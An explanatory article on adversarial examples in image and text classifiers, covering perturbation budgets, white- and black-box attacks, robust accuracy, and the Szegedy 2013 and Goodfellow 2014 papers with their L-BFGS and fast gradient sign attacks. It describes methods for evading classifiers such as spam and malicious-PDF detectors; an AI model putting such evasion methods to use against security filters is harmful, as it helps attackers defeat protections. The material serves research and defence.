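# Adversarial examples in image and text classifiers, and what interpretability reveals about them

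## What a classifier computes and what counts as an adversarial example

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier may label a photograph "cat" or "ship"; a text classifier may label a film review positive or negative, or an email spam or legitimate. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and the best make few mistakes on new examples of the same kind. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. The alteration may be a pattern of noise too faint to notice in a photograph, or one changed word in a review. Such inputs matter for security because spammers and malware writers have good reason to look for them. They also help researchers study what a network has learned, because a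 mistake that no person would make is a clue to what the network relies on.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past simple filters by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of honest mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Domingos, 2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms of the time assumed that nobody was changing the data in response to them. *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013) then gave a general gradient-based method for evading classifiers. It showed that an attacker with full knowledge of a simple detector of malicious PDF files could almost always get past it by adding five to ten keywords to the file. In the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) independently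 reported that tiny changes to images make deep image classifiers fail, and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

### From pixels and words to a label

A network computes with numbers, so the input must become a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This is easy for images. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, is a list of 784 brightness values. Each is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue.

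*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the extra step that text needs. Software splits the text into characters or words and replaces each with a vector, so a sentence becomes a sequence of vectors. The crudest scheme, one-hot encoding, gives each word a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Methods such as word2vec learn much shorter vectors from large bodies of text, and words with related meanings tend to get vectors that are close together.

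The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer turns one vector into another, whose entries are that layer's activations, using adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score is the label. A formula called softmax converts the scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

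People usually read these numbers as confidences, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a label with confidence 0.9 is right nine times in ten. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "ship". The confidences are then about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If a change to the image lowers the "cat" score to 1.4 and raises the "dog" score to 1.6, the confidence in "cat" falls to 0.43, the confidence in "dog" rises to 0.53, and the label changes to "dog".

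The loss measures how wrong the output is for an input whose true label is y. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p(y), which is zero when the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class and grows as that probability falls. In the example above, the loss for the cat rises from 0.35 to 0.84.

### Two gradients of the same loss

Training and attacking a network both work on the loss, L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights and x for the input. The difference, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set it out, lies in what stays fixed. Training holds the examples fixed and looks for weights that make the loss small:

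minimise L(θ, x, y) over θ

An attack holds the weights fixed and looks for a change δ to one input that makes the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over the permitted δ

Both searches use a gradient, a list of slopes. The training gradient has one entry per weight, often many millions, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes steps against this gradient, averaged over many examples, and the changed weights affect how the network handles every later input. The input gradient has one entry per input value, which makes 784 entries for the handwritten digit. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. An attacker steps along this gradient, changing a single image and leaving the network as it was. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the training gradient, can also compute the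 input gradient with little extra work, so anyone who has a copy of a network can attack it with little computation.

Mądry and colleagues also conclude from the two formulas that ordinary training gives little reason to expect a network to withstand an opponent who picks the worst nearby input. The objective in ordinary training is a low average loss on data drawn from the same source as the training set, which doesn't account for such an opponent.

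### The formal definition and the budget

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x. In the definition used by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size under some norm, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. This is the untargeted case, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack aims for a particular class t, so the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, compares the new label with the true label y rather than the original prediction. The two comparisons give the same result whenever the classifier labelled the original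 input correctly.

Researchers use a norm as a substitute for human judgment because a person can't check every image that an attack tries. They choose a budget, the maximum allowed norm of the change, small enough that the correct label should stay the same for every image within it. The two most common norms are L-infinity, which is the largest change to any single value, and L2, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squares).

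For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which is 8 brightness levels on the original 0-to-255 scale, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because brightness can't go below zero. An attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel image by up to that much at once. The usual L2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which is enough to move every value by about 2 levels or a single value by 127. A result measured under one norm is therefore little guide to results under the other. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255.

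These budgets are a convention, and they exclude some changes that a viewer wouldn't notice. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but the pixel values along a sharp edge may change by far more than 8 levels. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

Researchers also differ over what the attack should optimise. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio and Roli argue that this suits studying a network's sensitivity but is a poor test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary between two labels. They propose fixing the budget and finding the most confident mistake within it. Most later evaluations also fix the budget, and they usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small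 steps along the input gradient and brings the image back inside the budget after each one.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be the full list of confidences or just the final label. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the strongest attacker. Black-box attacks are more realistic and still work well. The attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different inputs and measuring how the confidences change. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

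Attackers can also work without the target's gradient. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer, so an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and send the result to the real target. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF detectors with a substitute trained on only 100 files, labelled by the target, and it worked almost as well as full access. Some real attackers use cruder methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 cases that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

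### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget. There are far too many perturbations to check one by one. Even if brightness moves only in whole levels, each value in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings at a budget of 8/255, and the number of permitted images runs to almost 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it infeasible at scale.

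Researchers estimate robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. This is an upper bound, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that the others missed. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that withstood the previous ones. In 2021 the top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58%. Adding a further attack lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%, a difference of two images in a test set of 10,000.

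That correction was trivial, but others have been large. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had looked reliable lost much of their measured robustness under AutoAttack. A common cause is gradient masking, where the loss is so flat around the input that its gradient gives the attack no direction to follow, although adversarial examples still exist. Biggio and colleagues encountered this in their 2013 experiments. Their neural networks seemed far more robust than their other classifiers until the researchers added a second term to the attack that pulled the malicious file towards the typical features of harmless ones. The attack then succeeded much more often.

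Researchers have devised checks for such failures. According to the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a larger perturbation budget should always make the attack succeed more often, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting a known weakness in the defended model and running the same attack again. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness. Certified methods instead prove that, for some share of inputs, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. That share is a lower bound, often far below the true figure.

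### Why text needs another definition

None of this arithmetic carries over directly to text, because a word can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker can still compute the gradient with respect to the word vectors, but a small step along it usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Counting the changed words doesn't help much either, since replacing "good" with "fine" and replacing it with "bad" both change one word, but only the first preserves the review's meaning. Wang and colleagues point out that a misspelled word may also be missing from the model's dictionary, in which case it has no vector from which to measure a distance.

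For text, researchers replace the requirement that a change be "small" with the requirement that the altered text keep the original meaning and that a reader not notice anything wrong with it. Attackers try to meet this requirement by changing characters, swapping words, or adding whole sentences. Researchers approximate it with the distance between word vectors or a cap on the number of edits, but these are rough proxies, so someone still has to read the sentences. Wang and colleagues show a commercial sentiment classifier that switched from negative to positive when "Excellent" replaced the word "I". The classifier is clearly wrong, but it is less clear whether a reader would notice a problem with the sentence. Robust accuracy for text depends heavily on how strictly researchers judge such cases.

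### Two kinds of interpretability

An attack shows that a classifier fails but not why. Interpretability refers to two kinds of methods for finding out what a model's decision depends on.

Attribution gives each pixel or word a share of the responsibility for the output. One method deletes a word and records how far the score drops. Another computes the input gradient, which attackers also use. The result is typically a heat map over the image or a few highlighted words. This shows where the evidence is, but not which feature the network used. If the map for a photograph of a stop sign highlights the sign, the network may be using the lettering, the red colour, or some fine texture that no person would notice.

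Mechanistic interpretability looks at the computation inside the network. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the model computes and uses. The working assumption, which Stevinson and colleagues spell out, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that a layer's activations are roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + … + a_M(x)v_M

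Here v_j is the direction for feature j and a_j(x) is how strongly the input x activates it. Researchers can find these directions with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a known property from the activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The sparse autoencoder does not need a list of properties in advance. Either method might find a direction that correlates with the classifier's decision but does not influence it, so researchers strengthen or remove the feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted.

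## Szegedy et al. 2013: tiny changes that make image classifiers fail

By about 2013, neural networks had begun to match people on several image-recognition benchmarks. Goodfellow (2018) recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that before then, mistakes on ordinary images were so common that most researchers had no interest in contrived ones. Many also assumed that a good classifier is smooth on a small scale, meaning that if it recognises a photograph, it should recognise every image that differs only slightly from it. Szegedy and colleagues, including Goodfellow, found that this assumption was false. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a very similar image that the network misclassified. ICLR, the conference that published the paper, credits it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

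The researchers studied three kinds of network. The smallest were simple classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The second was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The third had about a billion weights and had learned from ten million frames of YouTube video. The researchers added a classifier on top of it to separate cars from everything else.

### Searching for the smallest change

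The attack is targeted. It starts from an image x and a wrong label l of the attacker's choice, and looks for the shortest perturbation r (δ in the earlier formulas) that makes the network assign that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps each of them between black and white. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that this problem can be very hard to solve as it stands. One reason is that the label is all-or-nothing, so it gives no sign that a small step has brought the image closer to l. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label condition with the loss for l, which changes gradually:

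minimise c‖r‖₂ + L(θ, x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take better-aimed steps than plain gradient descent. "Box-constrained" means that it keeps each pixel within its allowed range. Such methods usually take too much computation for training a network but are practical for an attack, which has far fewer unknowns. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, count 146,523 unknowns for a colour photograph, while the largest networks of the time had hundreds of millions of weights.

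The weight c determines how heavily the optimiser penalises a larger change. If c is too high, the optimiser keeps r so small that the label never changes. If it is too low, the optimiser reaches l with a larger change than necessary. The attacker therefore runs the optimiser repeatedly to find the highest c that still produces l. Tabacof and Valle published a version of this search as an explicit algorithm. They put the weight on the loss instead of on the size of the change, so they look for the lowest weight that works. Their algorithm starts near zero, doubles the weight until the attack succeeds, and then repeatedly halves the interval between a weight that fails and one that succeeds.

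This procedure would find the shortest perturbation if the loss were convex, with a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the optimiser may stop in one that isn't the deepest. Each distance that Szegedy and colleagues reported is therefore an upper limit on the smallest change that would have worked.

### Ostriches and digits

The researchers measured distortion as the root mean square of the change, √(Σ rᵢ² / m), with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, they altered randomly chosen photographs that the network had classified correctly so that it labeled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels. The researchers had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible in print.

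On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test digits, but an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Networks of other designs also fell to 0% at distortions near 0.06, or about 15 brightness levels. These distortions were much larger than those that fooled AlexNet, and Tabacof and Valle likewise found the changes easier to see on digits than on photographs.

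For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the digits. This noise is about 16 times larger than the adversarial distortion and makes the digits hard to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Geometry explains much of the difference. An adversarial distortion of 0.06 spread over 784 pixels has a length of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7, all in one harmful direction. The noise has a length of about 28, but it is spread evenly over 784 directions, so its component along any one direction is typically only about 1. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore shows little about what a deliberate change of the same size can do.

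One set of MNIST results suggested that making a classifier harder to fool can also make it less accurate. The researchers trained a linear classifier three times, each time with a stronger penalty on large weights. The average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its error on ordinary digits rose from 7.4% to 20%.

### Do the same images fool other networks?

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit quirks specific to one network, which might come from its random starting weights or the particular examples it was trained on. If so, an image made to fool one network should not fool another. They first compared networks of different designs trained on the same digits. Adversarial examples made for one model fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time. These rates are hard to compare because the models that needed the largest distortions also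 produced the examples that transferred best, and a larger distortion is likely to cause more errors in any model.

In a second experiment, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, while B had larger hidden layers. The researchers made adversarial examples for A and tested all three networks on them. They then enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 and repeated the test, using random noise of similar size as a control.

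| Change to the digits | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B (same half) | Error of C (other half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, stretched | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% error is a weak effect, only a little over twice the error under noise. This is partly because the attack stops as soon as A misclassifies the image, so the image lies just past A's boundary and may not have reached C's. At 0.1, the error is 43%, compared with 2.7% under noise. Across the four pairings of networks trained on different halves of the data, the adversarial error at 0.1 ranged from 22% to 50%. A and C had no training images in common, so the shared weakness can't come from memorising the same examples. It must come from something both halves have in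 common, such as the task, the way digits look, or the training method.

Goodfellow credits the paper with the first observation of transfer. Biggio and colleagues had used a substitute model earlier that year, but it learned from the target's own labels, so some resemblance between the two was to be expected. Neither A nor C learned from the other's labels. An attacker might therefore need only a model trained on similar data, without access to the target.

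Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, replacing them with new ones as the network changed. A small MNIST network's error rate on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with only a penalty on large weights. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the activations of the hidden layers, and the slow L-BFGS search made the method impractical for larger networks.

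### How much each layer can magnify a change

The researchers then looked inside AlexNet for the source of the instability. A small change to the image becomes a change in the first layer's activations, then in the second layer's, and so on to the scores. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. In symbols, it is the smallest L_k for which

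‖φ_k(u) − φ_k(v)‖ ≤ L_k ‖u − v‖ for all u and v

where φ_k is the function that layer k computes. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which a computer can calculate. The other common operations, such as setting negative values to zero or keeping the largest value in each small patch, never increase a distance. The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound for the whole network. According to Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, this was the first such bound for a neural network.

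Szegedy and colleagues listed upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers that follow. The first layer alone may therefore nearly triple a change, and the product of all eight bounds is about 790,000.

A small bound L would guarantee that small changes to an image can't alter its label. Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by 10. A change of length ‖r‖ can narrow that lead by at most √2 · L · ‖r‖, so no change shorter than 10 / (√2 · L) can alter the label. If L were 1, the guarantee would cover changes shorter than about 7, including the average ostrich perturbation, which had a length of roughly 2.5. With L at 790,000, it covers only changes shorter than 0.000009, far less than one brightness level in one pixel. The bound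 also has to be small relative to the lead. Dividing every score by 1,000 shrinks the bound and the lead equally, so the guarantee stays the same.

A large bound doesn't show whether small input changes can cause large output changes, because the layers may never reach their maximum stretch together. For example, a first layer might stretch vertical changes tenfold and shrink horizontal ones to a tenth, and a second layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every distance unchanged.

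Later measurements found gaps of this kind in real networks. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a product of 2,510 for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, but the largest magnification of a very small change near 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44. The true constant could be higher, since the 500 may not include the worst input. It is still below the product because the direction that one layer stretches most is usually not one that the previous layer can produce, and because the steps between layers tend to shrink distances. Yet moving an image along its most sensitive direction by about a hundredth of the image's length changed the label the same AlexNet gave it, so a network doesn't need enormous magnification to have adversarial examples.

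Scaman and Virmaux found that the gap grows with depth. They trained small networks with two inputs, for which searching a fine grid gives a good estimate of the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the estimate was 6.6. With ten layers, the product was about 19,000 and the estimate was 17. They also proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that for three layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

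The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a more basic objection in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014), slides for a reading group. Shalizi called the analysis unpersuasive because the Lipschitz constant is a global property. It describes the network's behavior at the worst point in the space of all possible images, most of which look like static, whereas the puzzle is about images close to ordinary photographs. Szegedy and colleagues claimed only that the bounds are consistent with adversarial examples, and acknowledged that the bounds do not explain why the examples transfer.

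### Single units and random directions

The paper's other finding concerns a common method for interpreting networks. Researchers would take one unit in a hidden layer, collect the images that activated it most, and look for what those images had in common. If the top images all showed white flowers, they called the unit a white-flower detector. The method assumes that training sorts the useful properties of an image into separate units.

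Szegedy and colleagues compared this method with one that should fail if the assumption is right. If φ(x) is the vector of activations in a layer for image x, ranking images by unit i means ranking them by φ(x) · e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The researchers instead ranked images by φ(x) · v, where v is a random vector that mixes all the units. They did this for an MNIST network and for AlexNet, using images that the networks had not trained on. The top-ranked images for random directions looked just as coherent as those for single units. For example, one AlexNet unit picked out white flowers, and one random direction picked out white dogs. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole.

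If so, a catalogue of what each unit "detects" would explain little about how a network classifies images. But the evidence was a set of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. Shalizi pointed out that people are very good at finding themes in random collections, and cited an experiment in which people given random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". His objection weakens the claim about units as much as the claim about random directions. A fair test would have included randomly chosen groups of images, to measure how much meaning people read into them.

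In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured which concepts a network's units detect, instead of judging by eye. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they took the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how much these overlapped with each concept's regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the shared area was more than 4% of the combined area. This threshold is lenient, but the ranking of networks stayed the same under other thresholds.

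They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then rotated the layer's activation space at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, and measured again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. A network can therefore classify equally well whether or not its units are interpretable. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), single units were also a better match for most of the concepts shown than the best mixtures from a rotated layer.

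This contradicts the strong form of the 2013 claim, because units are special, at least in that network. The random directions may have looked meaningful because similar images have similar activations, so the images at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. A weaker form of the claim has held up better. Bau and colleagues accept that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units, which a list of individual units would miss. Researchers now usually look for features among directions in general. Later work also links overlapping directions to adversarial examples, which the 2013 paper did not do.

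### The pockets hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues ended by asking how a network that classifies new images well, and so has apparently learned something general, can misclassify an image very close to almost every one of them. They suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so they almost never appear in a test set, but also dense, like the rational numbers, so there is one close to virtually every test image. If so, finding them takes a deliberate search.

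Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the analogy with a toy classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A randomly chosen real number is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier scores 100% on any random test, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every test case. The example shows that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still make errors arbitrarily close to every input, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues offered only the general suggestion that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

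The analogy with the rational numbers can't be exact. Every neighbourhood of a number contains rationals, but the paper's Lipschitz bounds imply that any image the network classifies with a clear lead is surrounded by a region, however tiny, in which the label cannot change. This leaves open how large the pockets of adversarial examples are. The L-BFGS attack is poorly suited to measuring them, because for each image it returns a single point just past the boundary, with no indication of how far the error extends.

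In the transfer experiment, when the researchers stretched A's perturbations by about 60%, A still misread every digit, and B and C misread many more than before. This suggested that the errors did not lie in very small pockets, because stretching should often have carried the image out the far side. Tabacof and Valle later tested the area around adversarial images directly by adding random noise to 125 of them for each of three classifiers. Escaping the wrong label completely took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, although the correctly classified originals were even more stable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the pocket explanation altogether in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that the errors fill broad, continuous regions and depend more on the direction of the change than on the exact point.

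## Goodfellow et al. 2014: one gradient step and the linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are highly nonlinear. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. They used this idea to derive an attack that needs a single gradient computation instead of a long search, which made it fast enough to use during training. The attack works even if the explanation, which researchers still dispute, is wrong.

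### How small changes add up

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images. An image that stores each value in 8 bits discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when no pixel differs by more than that. A linear model may do so anyway. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x, and a perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The score rises most if the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one:

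δ = ε sign(w), which gives w · δ = ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

Here n is the number of values and m is the mean absolute weight. The sum Σ|wᵢ| is the L1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. The L-infinity size of this perturbation is ε for any image size, but its effect on the score grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attack shifts the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂. When all the weights have the same absolute size, this is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack then shifts the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much as the random noise. The ratio is smaller when the weights vary in size, and is about 44 if they follow a bell curve.

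Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a general version of this result. A linear classifier can withstand more random noise than adversarial perturbation, by a factor proportional to √n. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues found that heavy random noise did less harm than a much smaller deliberate change.

### The fast gradient sign method

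Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers try to keep them close to it, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input unchanged when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a network is nearly linear around an image, a first-order approximation should predict its loss well:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

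The gradient ∇ₓL now has the role that w had in the linear model. Each pixel contributes its own term to the product, so the attacker can choose the best change for each one separately. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. FGSM computes the gradient with one pass of backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS attack runs an optimiser many times for each image. FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε instead of searching for the smallest change that works, and it can miss adversarial examples when the loss curves within that range.

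The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "gibbon" after one step with ε = 0.007. On that network's input scale, this is about one brightness level. On MNIST the researchers used ε = 0.25, which is about 64 levels and easy to see. They argued that this larger change was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits. A softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one score per digit, misclassified 99.9% of them with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

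The success of such a crude attack is evidence for the linear view. The researchers also varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit and recorded the network's ten scores. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If the errors had occurred in small, scattered pockets, the label would have kept switching.

### Training on the attack

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, shows exactly what training on such examples does. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model's probability for class 1 be σ(w · x + b), where σ is the function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on one example is

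ζ(−y(w · x + b)), with ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z))

The function ζ, called softplus, always increases, so the attacker wants to make its argument as large as possible. A perturbation adds −y(w · δ) to that argument. The best choice is δ = −εy sign(w), which adds ε‖w‖₁ for either label. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))

The formula printed in the 2014 paper is ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w · x − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1 it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, as if the attack made the example easier to classify.

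The margin, y(w · x + b), is the amount by which the model favours the correct label. The attack changes the label when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the margin. In the numerical example above, where ε‖w‖₁ is 0.96, an image with a margin of 0.5 changes label and its loss doubles from 0.47 to 0.95. For an image with a margin of 10, the loss rises by less than 0.0001. The penalty therefore nearly disappears once the model is confident enough, whereas ordinary L1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss however confident the model is. Goodfellow and colleagues found weight decay much harsher in practice. A coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left a maxout network with over 5% error on its training data, while adversarial training at ε = 0.25 worked well.

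For deep networks, the researchers averaged the loss on each ordinary example with the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the weights changed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, later showed what this amounts to. When ε is small,

½L(x) + ½L(x + ε sign(∇ₓL)) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖₁

so the network pays for being accurate with a steep loss, and learns to keep the loss flat around each training image.

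Goodfellow and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy on ordinary digits. Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on them from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training and made 1.14% errors. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, about equal to the best result then known for methods that ignore the layout of the pixels. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

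Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and those made for the adversarially trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. So the two networks still shared some weak points. But all of these figures come from a one-step attack, the same kind used in the adversarial training, so they don't show how well the new network would resist a many-step attack such as PGD.

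### Other remedies and an exception

The researchers tried several other ways of making MNIST classifiers more robust. The table gives each model's error rate on FGSM digits at ε = 0.25 and, where reported, its average confidence on the digits it misclassified.

| Model | Error on adversarial digits | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
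| Maxout, trained with random noise of ±ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | – |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Training with random noise hardly helped because, as in the coin-toss example, the noise mostly cancels, so the network rarely meets a difficult case. An average of twelve networks was about as vulnerable as a single network, though it would have been less so if each had different weaknesses. Even when the attack used the gradient of only one of the twelve, the group misclassified 87.9% of the digits. The generative model, which had learned what digits look like as well as how to label them, misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but was no more resistant to attack than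 the others. The researchers noted that some other form of generative training might still work.

Each unit in the RBF network responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre, so confidence falls in every direction away from that centre, whereas a linear score keeps rising in one direction. The network made many mistakes, but almost never confident ones, and its average confidence on ordinary digits was 60.6%. This supports the idea that linearity produces the confident errors. However, RBF units generalise poorly, because an image can be far from the centre and still show the same digit. The researchers tried to build deeper networks with similar units, but every model whose units behaved enough like RBF units to resist attacks had a high error on its training data. They suspected that making networks easy to train generally conflicts with making them hard to fool.

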